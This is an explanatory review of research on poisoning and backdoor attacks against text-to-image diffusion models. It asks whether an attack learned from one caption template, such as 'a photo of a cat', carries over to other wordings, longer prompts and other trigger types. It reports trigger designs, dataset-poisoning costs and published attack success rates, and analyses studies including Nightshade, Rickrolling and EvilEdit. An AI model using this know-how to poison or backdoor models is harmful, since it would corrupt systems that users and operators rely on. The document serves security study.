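# Do Poisoning Attacks on Image Models Transfer Across Prompt Templates for the Same Concept?

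## What are prompt templates, and how can a text-to-image model be poisoned?

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E, turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. These models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images, which their makers collect from the web with little checking, and many companies that offer image generation build on a model that somebody else trained. An attacker can exploit either practice to poison a model, which means corrupting it through its training data or through fine-tuning (a later, shorter round of training) so that it misbehaves on inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, a user might type "a photo of a cat" and get a cartoon the attacker picked, while most other requests still work.

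A prompt template is the fixed wording around a concept, which is the thing or style a prompt asks for. "A photo of a cat" and "a picture of a cat" name the same concept in two different templates. The poisoning template is the one used in the poisoned images' captions, and the query template is the one a user later types, which may be different. An attack transfers across templates if its effect appears under a query template that the poisoned captions never used. Spillover is when the effect also appears for concepts the attacker didn't target, such as dogs in an attack on cats.

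### From "a photo of a cat" to an image

Most of the experiments use versions of Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design. "Latent" refers to a compressed form of the image. One network learns to shrink pictures to a smaller grid of numbers and to restore them, and the model generates images on the small grid because that takes much less computation.

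The prompt goes first to a text encoder. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, a model built at OpenAI to match images with captions (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000, and computes a vector for each. Together, these vectors form the text embedding. Each token's vector also depends on the tokens before it, so the vector for "cat" in "a photo of a cat" partly reflects "a photo of a". A new template therefore changes the numbers that reach the image generator even if the meaning stays the same, though the change may be too small to matter.

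Generation starts from random noise on the latent grid. A network called a U-Net estimates how much of the grid is noise, the program removes some of it, and the cycle repeats many times. The text steers every round through cross-attention layers, which compute

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here Q (the queries) comes from the half-finished image, K and V (the keys and values) come from the text embedding through two learned projection matrices, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The model compares each image region's query with every token's key. The better the match, the more of that token's value the model adds to the region, so a region that matches "cat" receives what the model has learned to associate with "cat". After the last round, a decoder turns the grid into a full-size picture.

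A text-to-image model can be poisoned through its training data. The trainer adds known noise to a training image, and the network predicts that noise using the caption as a hint. The error is the squared distance between the true and predicted noise. This objective doesn't check whether the caption is true, so if a cartoon is captioned "a photo of a cat", training moves the weights slightly towards drawing that cartoon whenever the model receives that caption's embedding.

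Not every model has these same parts. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second text encoder and a larger cross-attention context to Stable Diffusion, and Stable Diffusion 3 also has several encoders. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) criticizes an earlier attack on text encoders for being tested mainly on the outdated, single-encoder Stable Diffusion 1.5. The same criticism may also apply to other results that rest on one old model.

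### Where "a photo of a ..." comes from

*CHiLS* (2023), a paper on classifying images without further training, defines a prompt template as any caption-like phrase into which one can insert a class name. Templates were first used to improve this kind of classification with CLIP. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its own caption similar vectors, and to keep mismatched pairs apart. It can therefore classify an image by picking the class name whose vector is closest to the image's. Class names alone worked less well than names in templates, because some are ambiguous (ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, uses "crane" for both the machine and the bird) and captions on the web are rarely one word long. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%, and that averaging over 80 templates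 added another 3.5%.

Those gains show that wording has some effect inside CLIP even when the concept is the same. But they concern classification, so they are weak evidence of how much a picture changes when the template does.

Poisoning researchers adopted the template because it keeps the wording constant. If every query reads "a photo of a ...", any difference between the cat pictures and the dog pictures must come from the concept. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used it for both poisoned captions and standard queries. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) queried by default with "a photo of" an object or "a painting in" a given style. But when an experiment poisons and queries with the same sentence, its results cannot show whether the model has linked the attacker's image to "cat" or to the whole sentence.

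Attackers can also use more than one template. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) considers attacks on CLIP itself in which the attacker either builds captions from all 80 of CLIP's templates or searches for existing captions that contain the desired label.

### Concept, template and trigger

A trigger is the part of a prompt that sets off the bad behaviour. Sometimes it is a string unrelated to the request. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) describes a backdoor as a special case of targeted poisoning, in which a hidden behaviour stays dormant until a predefined trigger activates it. The paper's triggers include characters that look like ordinary letters but have different character codes.

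Consider "a phôto of a dog", a prompt that Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, used to test a backdoor detector. The concept is "dog", the template is "a photo of a", and the trigger is the "ô". A clean model draws a dog and the backdoored one draws a cat. Asking whether this attack transfers could mean several things:

- Does the "ô" still work in another sentence? Li and colleagues report that it does, for instance in "A dog digging a hôle in the dirt."
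- Does the "ô" work on other concepts, so that a boat also becomes a cat? In one version of the attack by Struppek and colleagues it should, since the altered encoder ignores the rest of the prompt and substitutes a text the attacker fixed in advance.
- Does the template do anything by itself? It should not. A user who types "a photo of a dog" in plain letters should get a dog.

An attacker could also do without the "ô" and pair captions about dogs with pictures of cats. Because a dog is an everyday concept, anyone who asks for one may set off the attack. If all the captions read "a photo of a dog", nothing in them identifies "dog" as the word that matters. The model could have learned to associate cats with the word, the whole sentence or something in between, and only a test with other wordings can show which.

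Li and colleagues tested five backdoors with added or hijacked strings in varied sentences and report that the effect held up. This is transfer across templates in a fairly weak sense, because every prompt contained the same unchanged trigger. Other triggers depend more on the wording. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023), the phrase "I love diffusion" worked only when it appeared in full at the very start of the prompt. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers based on sentence structure as highly sensitive to rewording, and proposes one based on meaning, which different sentences can share.

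| Kind of trigger | Example | What must survive a rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible or look-alike character | "a phôto of a dog" | The character |
| Chosen word or word pair | "latte"; "cute dog" | The exact words |
| Added phrase | "I love diffusion" | The full phrase, in its place |
| Sentence structure | A particular syntactic pattern | The structure |
| Everyday concept | "dog" | The concept, if the attack transfers |
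| Whole meaning | Subject, action, object and scene together | The full meaning |

### Who chooses the captions

Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can reach, and this affects how much say they have over the wording.

Shan and colleagues assume an attacker who can add image-caption pairs to the training data but has no access to the training process. Although the training data may contain hundreds of millions of pairs, few of them concern any single concept. In a large open dataset that Shan and colleagues examined, about 0.1% of the images were associated with "dog" and 0.04% with "fantasy". The poison competes with this small share of the data and with closely related material, so an attack using a few hundred bad pairs is far more feasible than the size of the dataset suggests.

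Getting images into such a dataset is also easier than it sounds. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and that the content at an address can change after the list is published. They estimated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. They knew of no real attack of this sort at the time, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they examined adopted integrity checks after being warned. An attacker who replaces images this way can look for useful captions but cannot rewrite them, so the captions on the poisoned images would probably vary widely in wording.

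The attacker in Wu and colleagues' study has more freedom, controlling the fine-tuning and choosing the images, the concept and the exact caption. Such an attacker might be an outside contractor or someone who uploads a doctored model for others to download. In the basic attack, every poisoned caption for a given concept is identical. This makes it a hard test of transfer across templates, because the model learns the attack from only one wording.

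Other attacks change the model's weights more directly. Struppek and colleagues retrain only the text encoder, so that prompts with the trigger get the embedding of a text the attacker chose. Chen and colleagues edit the key and value projections in the cross-attention layers. Such direct edits stretch the definition of poisoning, but researchers study them alongside it, and they are relevant to transfer across templates because the attacker can deliberately supply several paraphrases. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) adds two more routes: the human-feedback stage of training, and the captioning model that writes descriptions for other models' training images.

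A transfer result from one of these settings therefore needs checking before it is applied to another, because an effect that generalises after training on many paraphrases may not generalise after training on one sentence.

### How experiments measure the effect

Struppek and colleagues argue that a plain success rate suits image generators poorly, because the effect is more qualitative than a wrong label. The effects also differ, and Li and colleagues list four: a swapped object, an inserted patch, an added style, and one fixed image that appears every time. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, proposes a standard evaluation with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, as the judge. Papers still report different quantities, but three recur.

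Attack success rate is the share of generated images that show the attacker's intended result. Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 images with the poisoned model and had a CLIP classifier assign each to one of 91 objects or 30 styles. An image counted as a success if its label differed from the concept in the prompt. Clean models also produce some mismatches, so the measured rate has a floor of just under 8%. In a separate check, 185 people rated how well the prompts described the images. Both methods measure the loss of the requested concept, so if an attacker wanted dogs to become cats and the model drew a fork, the classifier would still count a success.

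Image similarity to the target is the main measure in Wu and colleagues' work. They generated 100 images per prompt, turned each into a vector with an image encoder called BLIP, and averaged the cosine similarity between those vectors and the vector of the target image:

S = (1/m) Σₖ sim(E(iₖ), E(target))

where m is the number of images, iₖ is the k-th image and E is the encoder. They report it as a percentage, which invites misreading. A score of 80% does not mean that 80 images out of 100 succeeded. Nor does the scale start anywhere near zero in practice: pictures of trucks and pictures of cats from the clean model had an average similarity of 60.49% under the same encoder. The useful part of the scale may be quite narrow.

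The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, and lower scores are better. It is used to check whether poisoning has damaged outputs the attacker didn't mean to change. Wu and colleagues computed it on 2,000 captions from MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and their clean model scored 40.404. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs the poisoned model to score close to that.

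However, a poisoned model can score well on average and still fail on prompts related to the target concept. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, argue that the target concept makes up so little of a general test set that these failures barely affect the average. They studied a text encoder with a backdoor whose target was the style "black and white photo". The prompt "a black and white photo of a cat", which contained no trigger, produced a colour image.

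### What one bad prompt gives away

Suppose a company that runs an image service learns that "a photo of a cat" produces a hateful cartoon. It can block that sentence within minutes, which solves the problem if the model has tied the cartoon to the exact sentence. But if the model has tied it to "cat", every other sentence about cats is still dangerous, and the company would have to block a word that its customers use all day. The cause could also be an invisible character inserted by a prompt-writing tool, in which case the company should strip the character without blocking the sentence.

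The one report fits all of these possibilities, so the company can't determine the scope of the attack from it alone. To find out, it would have to change one part of the prompt at a time. Wu and colleagues did this on a small scale by keeping the concept and changing the template.

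## Does poison learned with "a photo of a cat" also work for "a picture of a cat"?

The poison carried over between templates in the one direct test of this question. Wu and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with captions that all read "a photo of a cat" and then requested cats using three templates. The pictures resembled the attacker's image about equally in all three. Wu and colleagues first released the paper in October 2023 and presented a revised version in August 2025 at the USENIX Security Symposium, a major computer security conference.

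The evidence for transfer across these templates consists of three scores from one poisoned model.

### The poisoned model

The attacker's image was the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature used as an online meme. Wu and colleagues captioned 20 close variants of it "a photo of a cat", then fine-tuned the model on these and one ordinary picture of a dog, captioned "a photo of a dog". They added the dog picture to limit spillover, because without it the model also produced the caricature when asked for a dog.

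The dog picture may also have affected which words the model linked to the caricature. Its caption used the same template as the twenty poisoned captions and differed only in the animal's name. This contrast, which the identical poisoned captions could not provide on their own, might have led the model to link the caricature to "cat" rather than to "a photo of a". Wu and colleagues report no template comparison for the attack without the dog, so it is not known whether this happened.

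### Three templates, three scores

The table gives the scores from the template test and two related tests. Each score is the average similarity between the generated pictures and the attacker's meme.

| Test | Prompt or model | Similarity to the meme |
|---|---|---|
| Template (Stable Diffusion 2.0, Happy Merchant) | "a photo of a cat" (the poisoning template) | 80.93% |
| | "an image of a cat" | 80.50% |
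| | "a picture of a cat" | 82.05% |
| Adjective (Pepe the Frog) | "cartoon frog", no adjective | 82.47% |
| | "popular cartoon frog" | 83.49% |
| | "political cartoon frog" | 83.64% |
| | "naked cartoon frog" | 81.31% |
| Model version (Happy Merchant) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 82.37% |
| | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 80.93% |
| | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 79.70% |

The highest of the three scores came from a template that the poisoned captions never used. If the model had tied the caricature to the exact sentence in the captions, the first score should have been well above the other two. A service that blocked only the sentence "a photo of a cat" would still have shown the caricature to people who typed "a picture of a cat".

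The order of the three scores probably means nothing. Wu and colleagues give no error bars for this test, but suppose the scores of individual pictures had a standard deviation of 5 points. The average over 100 pictures would then have a standard error of 0.5 points, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.7. The gap of 1.12 points between "picture" and "photo" would be about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

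Training runs seem to differ by more than templates do. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues report that adding a clean dog picture lowered the score for cats by 5.39 points, averaged over five runs with randomly chosen dog pictures. The score without a dog picture was about 82%, so the five runs must have averaged about 77%. The model in the template test scored 80.93% with what looks like the same set-up, so it may have been one of the more strongly poisoned models. This doesn't bias the comparison between templates, since all three prompts went to the same model. But the test covers only one training run, and results vary a fair amount between runs.

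An earlier version of the paper compared the templates in a chart and described performance across them as "approximately similar". The chart seems to have covered more than one poisoned model. The published version gives exact scores, but only for the Happy Merchant.

### What a score of 80% means

The score is an average of BLIP similarities, not a success rate, so users can get quite different results from models with the same score. For example, if near-copies of a meme scored 90% and ordinary cats 50%, a model that drew 75 near-copies and 25 ordinary cats would score 80%. A model could also score 80% if every picture it drew was a moderately good likeness of the meme.

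Wu and colleagues don't report how ordinary pictures of cats score against the same meme, which makes the 80.93% hard to interpret. They could have measured this baseline by running the three prompts through the unpoisoned model. Without it, we can at best compare the score with others from the same research.

The meme variants that Wu and colleagues used for poisoning were all at least 90% similar to the original. A generated near-copy should therefore score about 90%, and the poisoned cats scored noticeably lower.

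The slides for Wu and colleagues' conference talk compare ordinary pictures with each other, using the clean model. Pictures of cats had an average similarity of 86.67% to one another. Their similarity was 74.57% to pictures of dogs, 66.72% to airplanes, and 62.23% to trucks (slightly higher than the 60.49% in the paper). None of these is the missing baseline, which would compare ordinary cats with the caricature. But photographs of cats presumably look less like a cartoon of a man than like photographs of dogs, so that baseline is very likely below 75%.

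They may score well below it. When Wu and colleagues used only five poisoned images of another meme, Pepe the Frog, the model produced a mixture of real cats and cats with some of the meme's features, such as its cartoon style, and the score was 52.85%. In a model poisoned with the Happy Merchant without the clean dog picture, requests for trucks scored 54.95%, even though the meme had spilled over into some of the truck pictures. A baseline between 50% and 70% for ordinary cats seems plausible, but this is a guess from indirect evidence.

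One result complicates the guess. For the Happy Merchant, the clean dog picture lowered the score for dogs by an average of 10.92 points, from about 82% to about 71%, and Wu and colleagues describe the resulting pictures as harmless images of dogs. Either ordinary dogs score about 71% when compared with this caricature, or some of the pictures included in the average still contained it. If the first explanation is right, only about ten points separate a harmless set of pictures from a thoroughly poisoned set. Even then, the three templates differ by just 1.55 points and all score at the poisoned end of that range, so the poisoning probably does transfer between them.

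The scores don't seem to depend on the encoder, since Wu and colleagues got similar results with CLIP in place of BLIP. For the main attack, they also measured how well the pictures matched the prompt and whether a classifier still recognised a cat in them. They don't report either measure for the template test, so we don't know whether cats were more recognisable in pictures generated from "an image of a cat" than in those from "a photo of a cat".

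Wu and colleagues acknowledge the lack of human raters as a limitation. Whether a picture is hateful depends on whether people recognise the meme in it, and an average over embeddings may not measure that reliably.

### Adding an adjective

Wu and colleagues also kept the template the same and added an adjective before the concept. The meme was Pepe the Frog, the poisoned concept was "cartoon frog", and the clean picture showed a cartoon dog. Adding "popular", "political" or "naked" changed the score by at most 1.17 points. Two of the adjectives raised it and one lowered it.

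This looks like further evidence that small changes of wording don't matter. In one respect it is a harder test than swapping "photo" for "picture", because an adjective changes what the user is asking for and sits right next to the concept.

But the missing baseline is a more serious problem here. Pepe the Frog is a cartoon frog, and Wu and colleagues chose the phrase because an automatic captioning program had described the meme in roughly those words. A clean model prompted for a cartoon frog would presumably draw something fairly similar to Pepe. In a related experiment with five poisoned images, "cartoon frog" reached 84.86% and "dog" only 49.32%, and some of that gap may have existed before the poisoning. So the adjective prompts might have scored fairly high even if the poison had transferred poorly. The cat test doesn't have this weakness, since nobody would expect an ordinary cat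 to resemble the Happy Merchant.

### Other versions of Stable Diffusion

The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, with scores close to the one for 2.0. Each model has only one score in this comparison, and the score for 2.0 is the same 80.93% that appears in the template test for "a photo of a cat". The comparison therefore seems to have used the poisoning template throughout. It shows that all three models can learn the attack, but only version 2.0 has scores for the other two templates, so the evidence for transfer across templates is limited to that version.

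Wu and colleagues could not run the attack on closed models such as the DALL-E family, because outsiders can only send them prompts and cannot fine-tune them freely. They expect it to work there too, because these models also turn a prompt into text embeddings that guide the image. That is reasonable given the general design, but it doesn't show how sensitive a particular model would be to a change of template.

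### How far three templates can take the argument

"Photo", "image" and "picture" are near-synonyms, and they fill the same slot in otherwise identical short phrases. The test rules out the possibility that the model reacts only to the exact string in the captions. It is much weaker evidence that the model reacts to "cat" wherever the word appears. The results would look the same if the model had linked the caricature only to short requests of the form "a picture of a cat". The single word "cat" would have been a more demanding test, and so would "an oil painting of a cat", because it describes a different kind of image.

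Every prompt in the template test also names only one concept. A prompt like "a cat asleep on a sofa beside a window" gives the model other things to draw, which may weaken the poison's effect or limit it to one part of the picture.

The test also keeps the word "cat" itself, and the results include no prompts for a kitten or a tabby. Wu and colleagues mention the possibility of such substitutions, such as "toad" for "frog", when they discuss misuse, but they report no score for that example.

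The choice of meme is another reason for caution. The Happy Merchant was the easiest of the four memes for the model to learn. With five poisoned images, it scored 77.31%, against 52.85% for Pepe the Frog. With 20 poisoned images and no clean images, requests for cats scored about 82% for the Happy Merchant and between 66% and 74% for the other three memes. The Happy Merchant also did by far the most damage to unrelated prompts, raising the FID from 40.404 to 91.853. A strong effect that spreads easily to other concepts is likely to persist when "photo" is changed to "picture". A weaker effect might depend more on the wording, and the published scores don't cover that case.

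### Newer models and other languages

No published study appears to have repeated the template test on an image model from 2025 or 2026. The closest to an update is a doctoral thesis by the paper's first author, *Emerging Data-Centric Risks Across the AI Lifecycle* (Wu, 2025), which Wu defended in May 2026. The thesis gives the same scores for the same three versions of Stable Diffusion and adds no newer model.

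*Awakening the Hydra* (2026) covers a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, and compares simple prompts with complex ones. But its attack requires a rare trigger word alongside the everyday concept. The training also includes ordinary prompts with the trigger word added and their pictures unchanged, so that the word has no effect outside its assigned concept. Without the trigger word, "a photo of a cat" and "a picture of a cat" should both give normal cats. This kind of experiment can show whether the trigger word keeps working in new sentences, but not whether poison attached to "cat" in one template also works in another.

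Every prompt in Wu and colleagues' test was in English, and there seems to be no test in which the poisoned captions are in one language and the user's prompt is in another. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this for models that generate text in *TuBA*. They poisoned the fine-tuning data for one or two languages, and the backdoor also worked in languages whose data they had left clean, with an average success rate of 99% across 26 languages. Poison learned from "a photo of a cat" could plausibly also affect a user who types "ein Foto einer Katze", at least in an image model that understands both languages well. Changing the language replaces both the template and the word for the concept, so it would be a much stronger test than replacing "photo" with "picture".

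## Does the effect survive longer and more varied prompts?

Users usually add a setting, a style or a second object to a prompt like "a picture of a cat", and some prompts run to thirty words or more. Whether an attack still works on these longer prompts depends a good deal on the attack. Nightshade, the poisoning attack by Shan and colleagues, lost almost none of its effectiveness across more than 300 prompts per concept. Some backdoors that work every time in a short prompt almost never work when the trigger is at the end of a long caption. A few researchers have also built attacks in which the wording itself is the trigger, so rewording the prompt is supposed to switch the effect off.

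### Nightshade with more than 300 prompts

Nightshade changes what a model draws for an everyday word, with no special trigger. Shan and colleagues released it as a tool for artists and studios who want to discourage AI companies from training on their pictures without permission. To make "dog" produce cats, Nightshade takes real pictures of dogs with their real captions and alters the pixels slightly. People still see a dog that matches the caption, so the altered pair is hard to spot by eye. But the model's image encoder computes features close to those of a cat, so training links the caption to cats.

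Nightshade's captions contain the target word and focus on it, while the rest of the wording varies. The concept is the main thing the captions have in common, so they single it out in a way that Wu and colleagues' identical captions do not. In this respect Nightshade's task is easier than the cat attack's, because the effect only has to carry over from many wordings to some more. But Nightshade's query prompts differ from one another far more than "photo", "image" and "picture" do.

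For the prompt test, Shan and colleagues poisoned SDXL with 200 altered pictures for a given concept. They then generated five images per prompt, using four kinds of prompt from earlier research on personalised image generation.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Prompts per concept | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | "A photo of a dog" | 1 | 91% |
| New setting | "A dog in Amazon rainforest" | 20 | 90% |
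| New viewpoint | "Back view of a dog" | 4 | 91% |
| Art style | "A dog in style of Van Gogh" | 195 | 90% |
| Changed property | "A blue dog" | 100 | 89% |

The art-style prompts are the most useful part of this test because there are many of them and they are meant to produce a different kind of image. The viewpoint result is less firm, since four prompts give only 20 images per concept. Shan and colleagues don't say how many concepts they averaged over.

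They also don't report how a clean model scores on the same prompts. With default prompts, the CLIP classifier mislabels just under 8% of clean images, and it may well mislabel more when the dog is blue or looks like a Van Gogh. That would inflate the success rate for the unusual prompts and could hide a real drop. That drop would probably be small, though. If the classifier mislabelled 20% of clean Van Gogh dogs, a measured success rate of 90% would mean that the poison had affected about 88% of the images, compared with about 90% for the default prompt.

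Longer prompts seem to weaken the attack somewhat. Shan and colleagues took 20 prompts of at least 30 words from a showcase of Midjourney images and replaced the original subject with the poisoned concept. They report a success rate above 80% but don't give the exact figure or name the model. In the one example they give, the poisoned concept is the subject of the picture, and the words around it describe its appearance. That example doesn't test whether the attack works when the poisoned concept is a minor detail in a long prompt.

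Two poisoned concepts can also take effect in the same prompt. Shan and colleagues poisoned one model so that "dog" produced cats and "fantasy art" produced impressionism. When a prompt contained both, the model generated a cat in an impressionist-like style. They show this only with sample images.

The exact wording of the poisoned captions also seems to matter little. Shan and colleagues discarded every caption in the training data and had a captioning program write new ones, and the attack success rate fell by less than 6%. A Nightshade picture of a dog still looks like a dog to the captioning program, so the new captions often named the poisoned concept or a related one. This mostly preserved the link between the concept and the altered pictures.

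### Backdoors that fade in long captions

Backdoors with an added trigger have a less consistent record. In *PEPPER*, which proposes a defence based on rewriting prompts, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that the original tests of some attacks used only short prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by the trigger. They tested four attacks on Stable Diffusion with such prompts and with 100 longer MSCOCO captions to which they added the trigger.

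- **Rickrolling** is Struppek and colleagues' attack on the text encoder, here with a single unusual letter as the trigger.
- **VillanDiffusion**, from *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023), fine-tunes the image generator and leaves the text encoder alone. The trigger produces one fixed picture.
- **Textual Inversion** is a technique for teaching a model a new word from a few pictures. An attacker can use it to give a word or phrase a false meaning.
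- **EvilEdit** changes the key and value projections in the cross-attention layers directly, without training images. In one version, "beautiful cat" produces a zebra.

The table gives the success rates with GPT-4o as the judge and no defence in place.

| Attack | Trigger | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | An Oriya letter | 94% | 52% |
| | An Armenian letter | 99% | 59% |
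| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 100% | 97% |
| | "sks" | 53% | 39% |
| | "[V]" | 97% | 41% |
| Textual Inversion | "beautiful car" | 100% | 42% |
| | "[V]" | 100% | 42% |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | 100% | 5% |
| | "mb pen" | 100% | 1% |

Only "latte coffee" came through nearly unharmed. EvilEdit went from complete success to almost none.

The mid-range figures are less certain than the highest and lowest ones. Chew and colleagues also used CLIP as a judge, and by its count the two Textual Inversion triggers had success rates of 30% and 21% in long prompts, well below GPT-4o's 42%. Both judges agreed with human annotators in at least 98.5% of cases. However, the annotators looked at images made with the defence switched on, when few attacks succeed, so this was a weak check on whether the judges recognise a successful attack. The choice of judge hardly matters for EvilEdit, because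 its success rate was at most 5% with either one.

But the long prompts also add another subject. In "a photo of beautiful cat", the trigger is the whole subject. In the long prompts that Chew and colleagues print, it comes after a description of something else, as in "A series of photos showing a person laying on a bed. beautiful cat". A clean model might draw only the person on the bed. The backdoored model would then have no cat to turn into a zebra, and the judge would count a failed attack. Chew and colleagues don't report how often a clean model draws the extra object in these prompts, so some of the drop may have little to do with the backdoor.

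Li and colleagues came to a very different conclusion about EvilEdit. They made the trigger the subject of varied sentences, such as "A cute dog jumps up to catch a frisbee", and report that the attack remained effective. They show sample pictures but give no success rate. The average CLIP similarity between prompt and picture is consistent with their claim. It was 0.317 for harmless prompts and 0.277 for prompts with the EvilEdit trigger, as one would expect if the model had drawn many of the dogs as cats. They make the same claim about Textual Inversion, which they test under another name and for which the similarity fell further, from 0.316 to 0.213.

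A third estimate for EvilEdit falls between the other two. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, measured an average success rate of 75.75% over four EvilEdit backdoors, with 100 prompts for each. The estimates may differ because EvilEdit tolerates a fair amount of extra wording as long as the trigger names the main subject, but this is a guess. Testing it would require moving the same trigger from the subject to the end within one set of captions.

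Rewording prompts without lengthening them did not stop EvilEdit. Chew and colleagues replaced words with synonyms in prompts containing "mb pen", or had a language model paraphrase them, and the backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because "mb" has no obvious synonym and may have remained in many of the rewritten prompts.

VillanDiffusion is the clearest case of a trigger that works in unrelated scenes, at least with some trigger words. Li and colleagues put "latte" and "kitty" into sentences about fireplaces, photo albums and rooftops, and the attacker's picture still appeared. They again rely on examples for this claim, but they also measured how similar the pictures were when the prompt varied. Similarity was 0.94 with the "latte" trigger and 0.82 for harmless prompts, as expected if the attack returns the same image every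 time.

Training on varied captions may explain part of VillanDiffusion's success. Chou and colleagues added the trigger to the end of many different captions from two datasets, one of celebrity portraits and one of Pokémon pictures, and tested it on held-out captions. The results depended on how much the trigger changed the caption's embedding. If the change was very small, the model could not distinguish captions with the trigger from those without it, and tended to produce the attacker's picture equally often for both. The invented word "mignneko" worked well on both datasets. "Anonymous" worked well on the portraits but badly on the Pokémon captions, so a trigger's effectiveness can depend on the surrounding text.

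### When the wording is the trigger

Zhang and colleagues built a backdoor into Stable Diffusion 1.4 by training its text encoder to recognise a grammatical pattern that is rare in real prompts. "This child in the park played with friends" and "The tree near the fence sways with wind" have different subjects but the same structure, so a model with this backdoor might generate an image of the Eiffel Tower at midnight for both. Across four such backdoors, the average success rate was 97.5%. This is the reverse of the cat attack, because the concepts can change freely but the template has to stay the same.

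Small edits to the trigger sentence are supposed to deactivate it. When Zhang and colleagues added, removed or reordered words, their sample pictures returned to normal. The model had to learn this from training data that included edited versions of the trigger sentences as counter-examples, for which it was supposed to produce normal pictures.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model without the counter-examples. It responded to every trigger sentence, but it produced the attacker's image for edited sentences as well. A detector that looks for pictures that stay alike when the prompt changes flagged 100% of its trigger prompts. With counter-examples, the figure was 14.5%. (Elsewhere in the paper the same detector flags only 0.75% for what seems to be the same attack, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

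*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a trigger that combines a chosen synonym with a chosen sentence form. For example, the attacker rewrites "A happy woman is talking on cell phone" as "When talking on cell phone, the female is very happy". A user who keeps the meaning but changes either the synonym or the sentence form should get an ordinary picture.

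According to a summary of *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* on the website Paper Notes, the synonym alone set off the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 80.1% of cases, and the sentence form alone in 86.6%, when the training data had no counter-examples. Adding counter-examples for both reduced these rates to 1.9% and 4.7%. These figures are second-hand, but they agree with what Zhang and colleagues found in a different attack.

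In both of these attacks, the model reacted too broadly until it learned from its training data not to. Wu and colleagues' attack targeted an everyday concept, cats, and the fine-tuning data contained no normal cats with other captions from which the model could learn to restrict the caricature to "a photo of a cat". That may be one reason why "a picture of a cat" worked just as well.

### Why some attacks hold up better than others

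No experiment has changed one factor at a time, so any explanation, including the one below, is inferred from comparisons between attacks that differ in several ways at once.

Varied training captions probably help the effect survive, but they are not enough on their own. Nightshade uses varied captions, and its effect held up in every kind of prompt that Shan and colleagues tried. VillanDiffusion was also trained on varied captions, yet two of its three triggers succeeded less than half the time in Chew and colleagues' long prompts. Those prompts should have suited it, since the printed examples put the trigger at the end, where it had been during training.

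What the attack changed may matter more. Nightshade replaces the model's concept of a dog, which every prompt about a dog uses. EvilEdit adjusts how the cross-attention layers respond to one phrase, without training on whole captions. After a long description of a bedroom, the text encoder's vectors for "beautiful cat" will differ from those in "a photo of beautiful cat", and the edit may not work as well on them.

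The position of the trigger could matter for a related reason. A letter at the end of a prompt cannot change the vectors of the words before it, and those words still describe the ordinary scene. This might explain Rickrolling's drop to between 50% and 60%, if Chew and colleagues put its letters at the end too. It can't be the full explanation, because the "ô" in Li and colleagues' tests worked even when it came after "dog".

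Then there is competition from the rest of the prompt. Chew and colleagues explain the effect of length by the way cross-attention shares out its weights. For each region i of the image, the weights A on the M tokens of the prompt add up to one:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ = 1

If every token in a prompt of M tokens received the same attention weight, the trigger's share would be 1/M, or a fifth in a prompt of five tokens and a twentieth in a prompt of twenty.

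Real attention is much less even than that, because a region that matches "cat" can give that word most of its weight. Stable Diffusion also pads every prompt to the same number of tokens, so M doesn't grow with the prompt. Chew and colleagues allow for this by counting only the tokens that effectively compete. Even so, length alone can't explain why "latte coffee" kept working in long captions, or why Nightshade still succeeded more than 80% of the time with 30 words or more.

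Whether the effect survives a longer prompt may depend more on what the extra words describe than on how many there are. In Nightshade's long prompts, at least in the printed example, they describe the poisoned object and so make the model more likely to draw it, while in Chew and colleagues' captions they describe another scene. The type of target could also matter. VillanDiffusion replaces the whole picture, so once its trigger works, none of the prompted scene remains to interfere with the target, whereas EvilEdit has to change one object among several.

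If this is right, the caricature that Wu and colleagues attached to "a photo of a cat" should appear more reliably for "a fluffy grey cat asleep on a sofa" than for a long street scene with a cat in one corner. They tested neither prompt. A direct comparison would train one model on the poisoned pictures with a single repeated caption and another on the same pictures with varied captions, then give both the same long prompts. That would separate the effect of the captions from the other differences between Nightshade and the cat attack.

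## Why does the effect follow the concept and not the wording?

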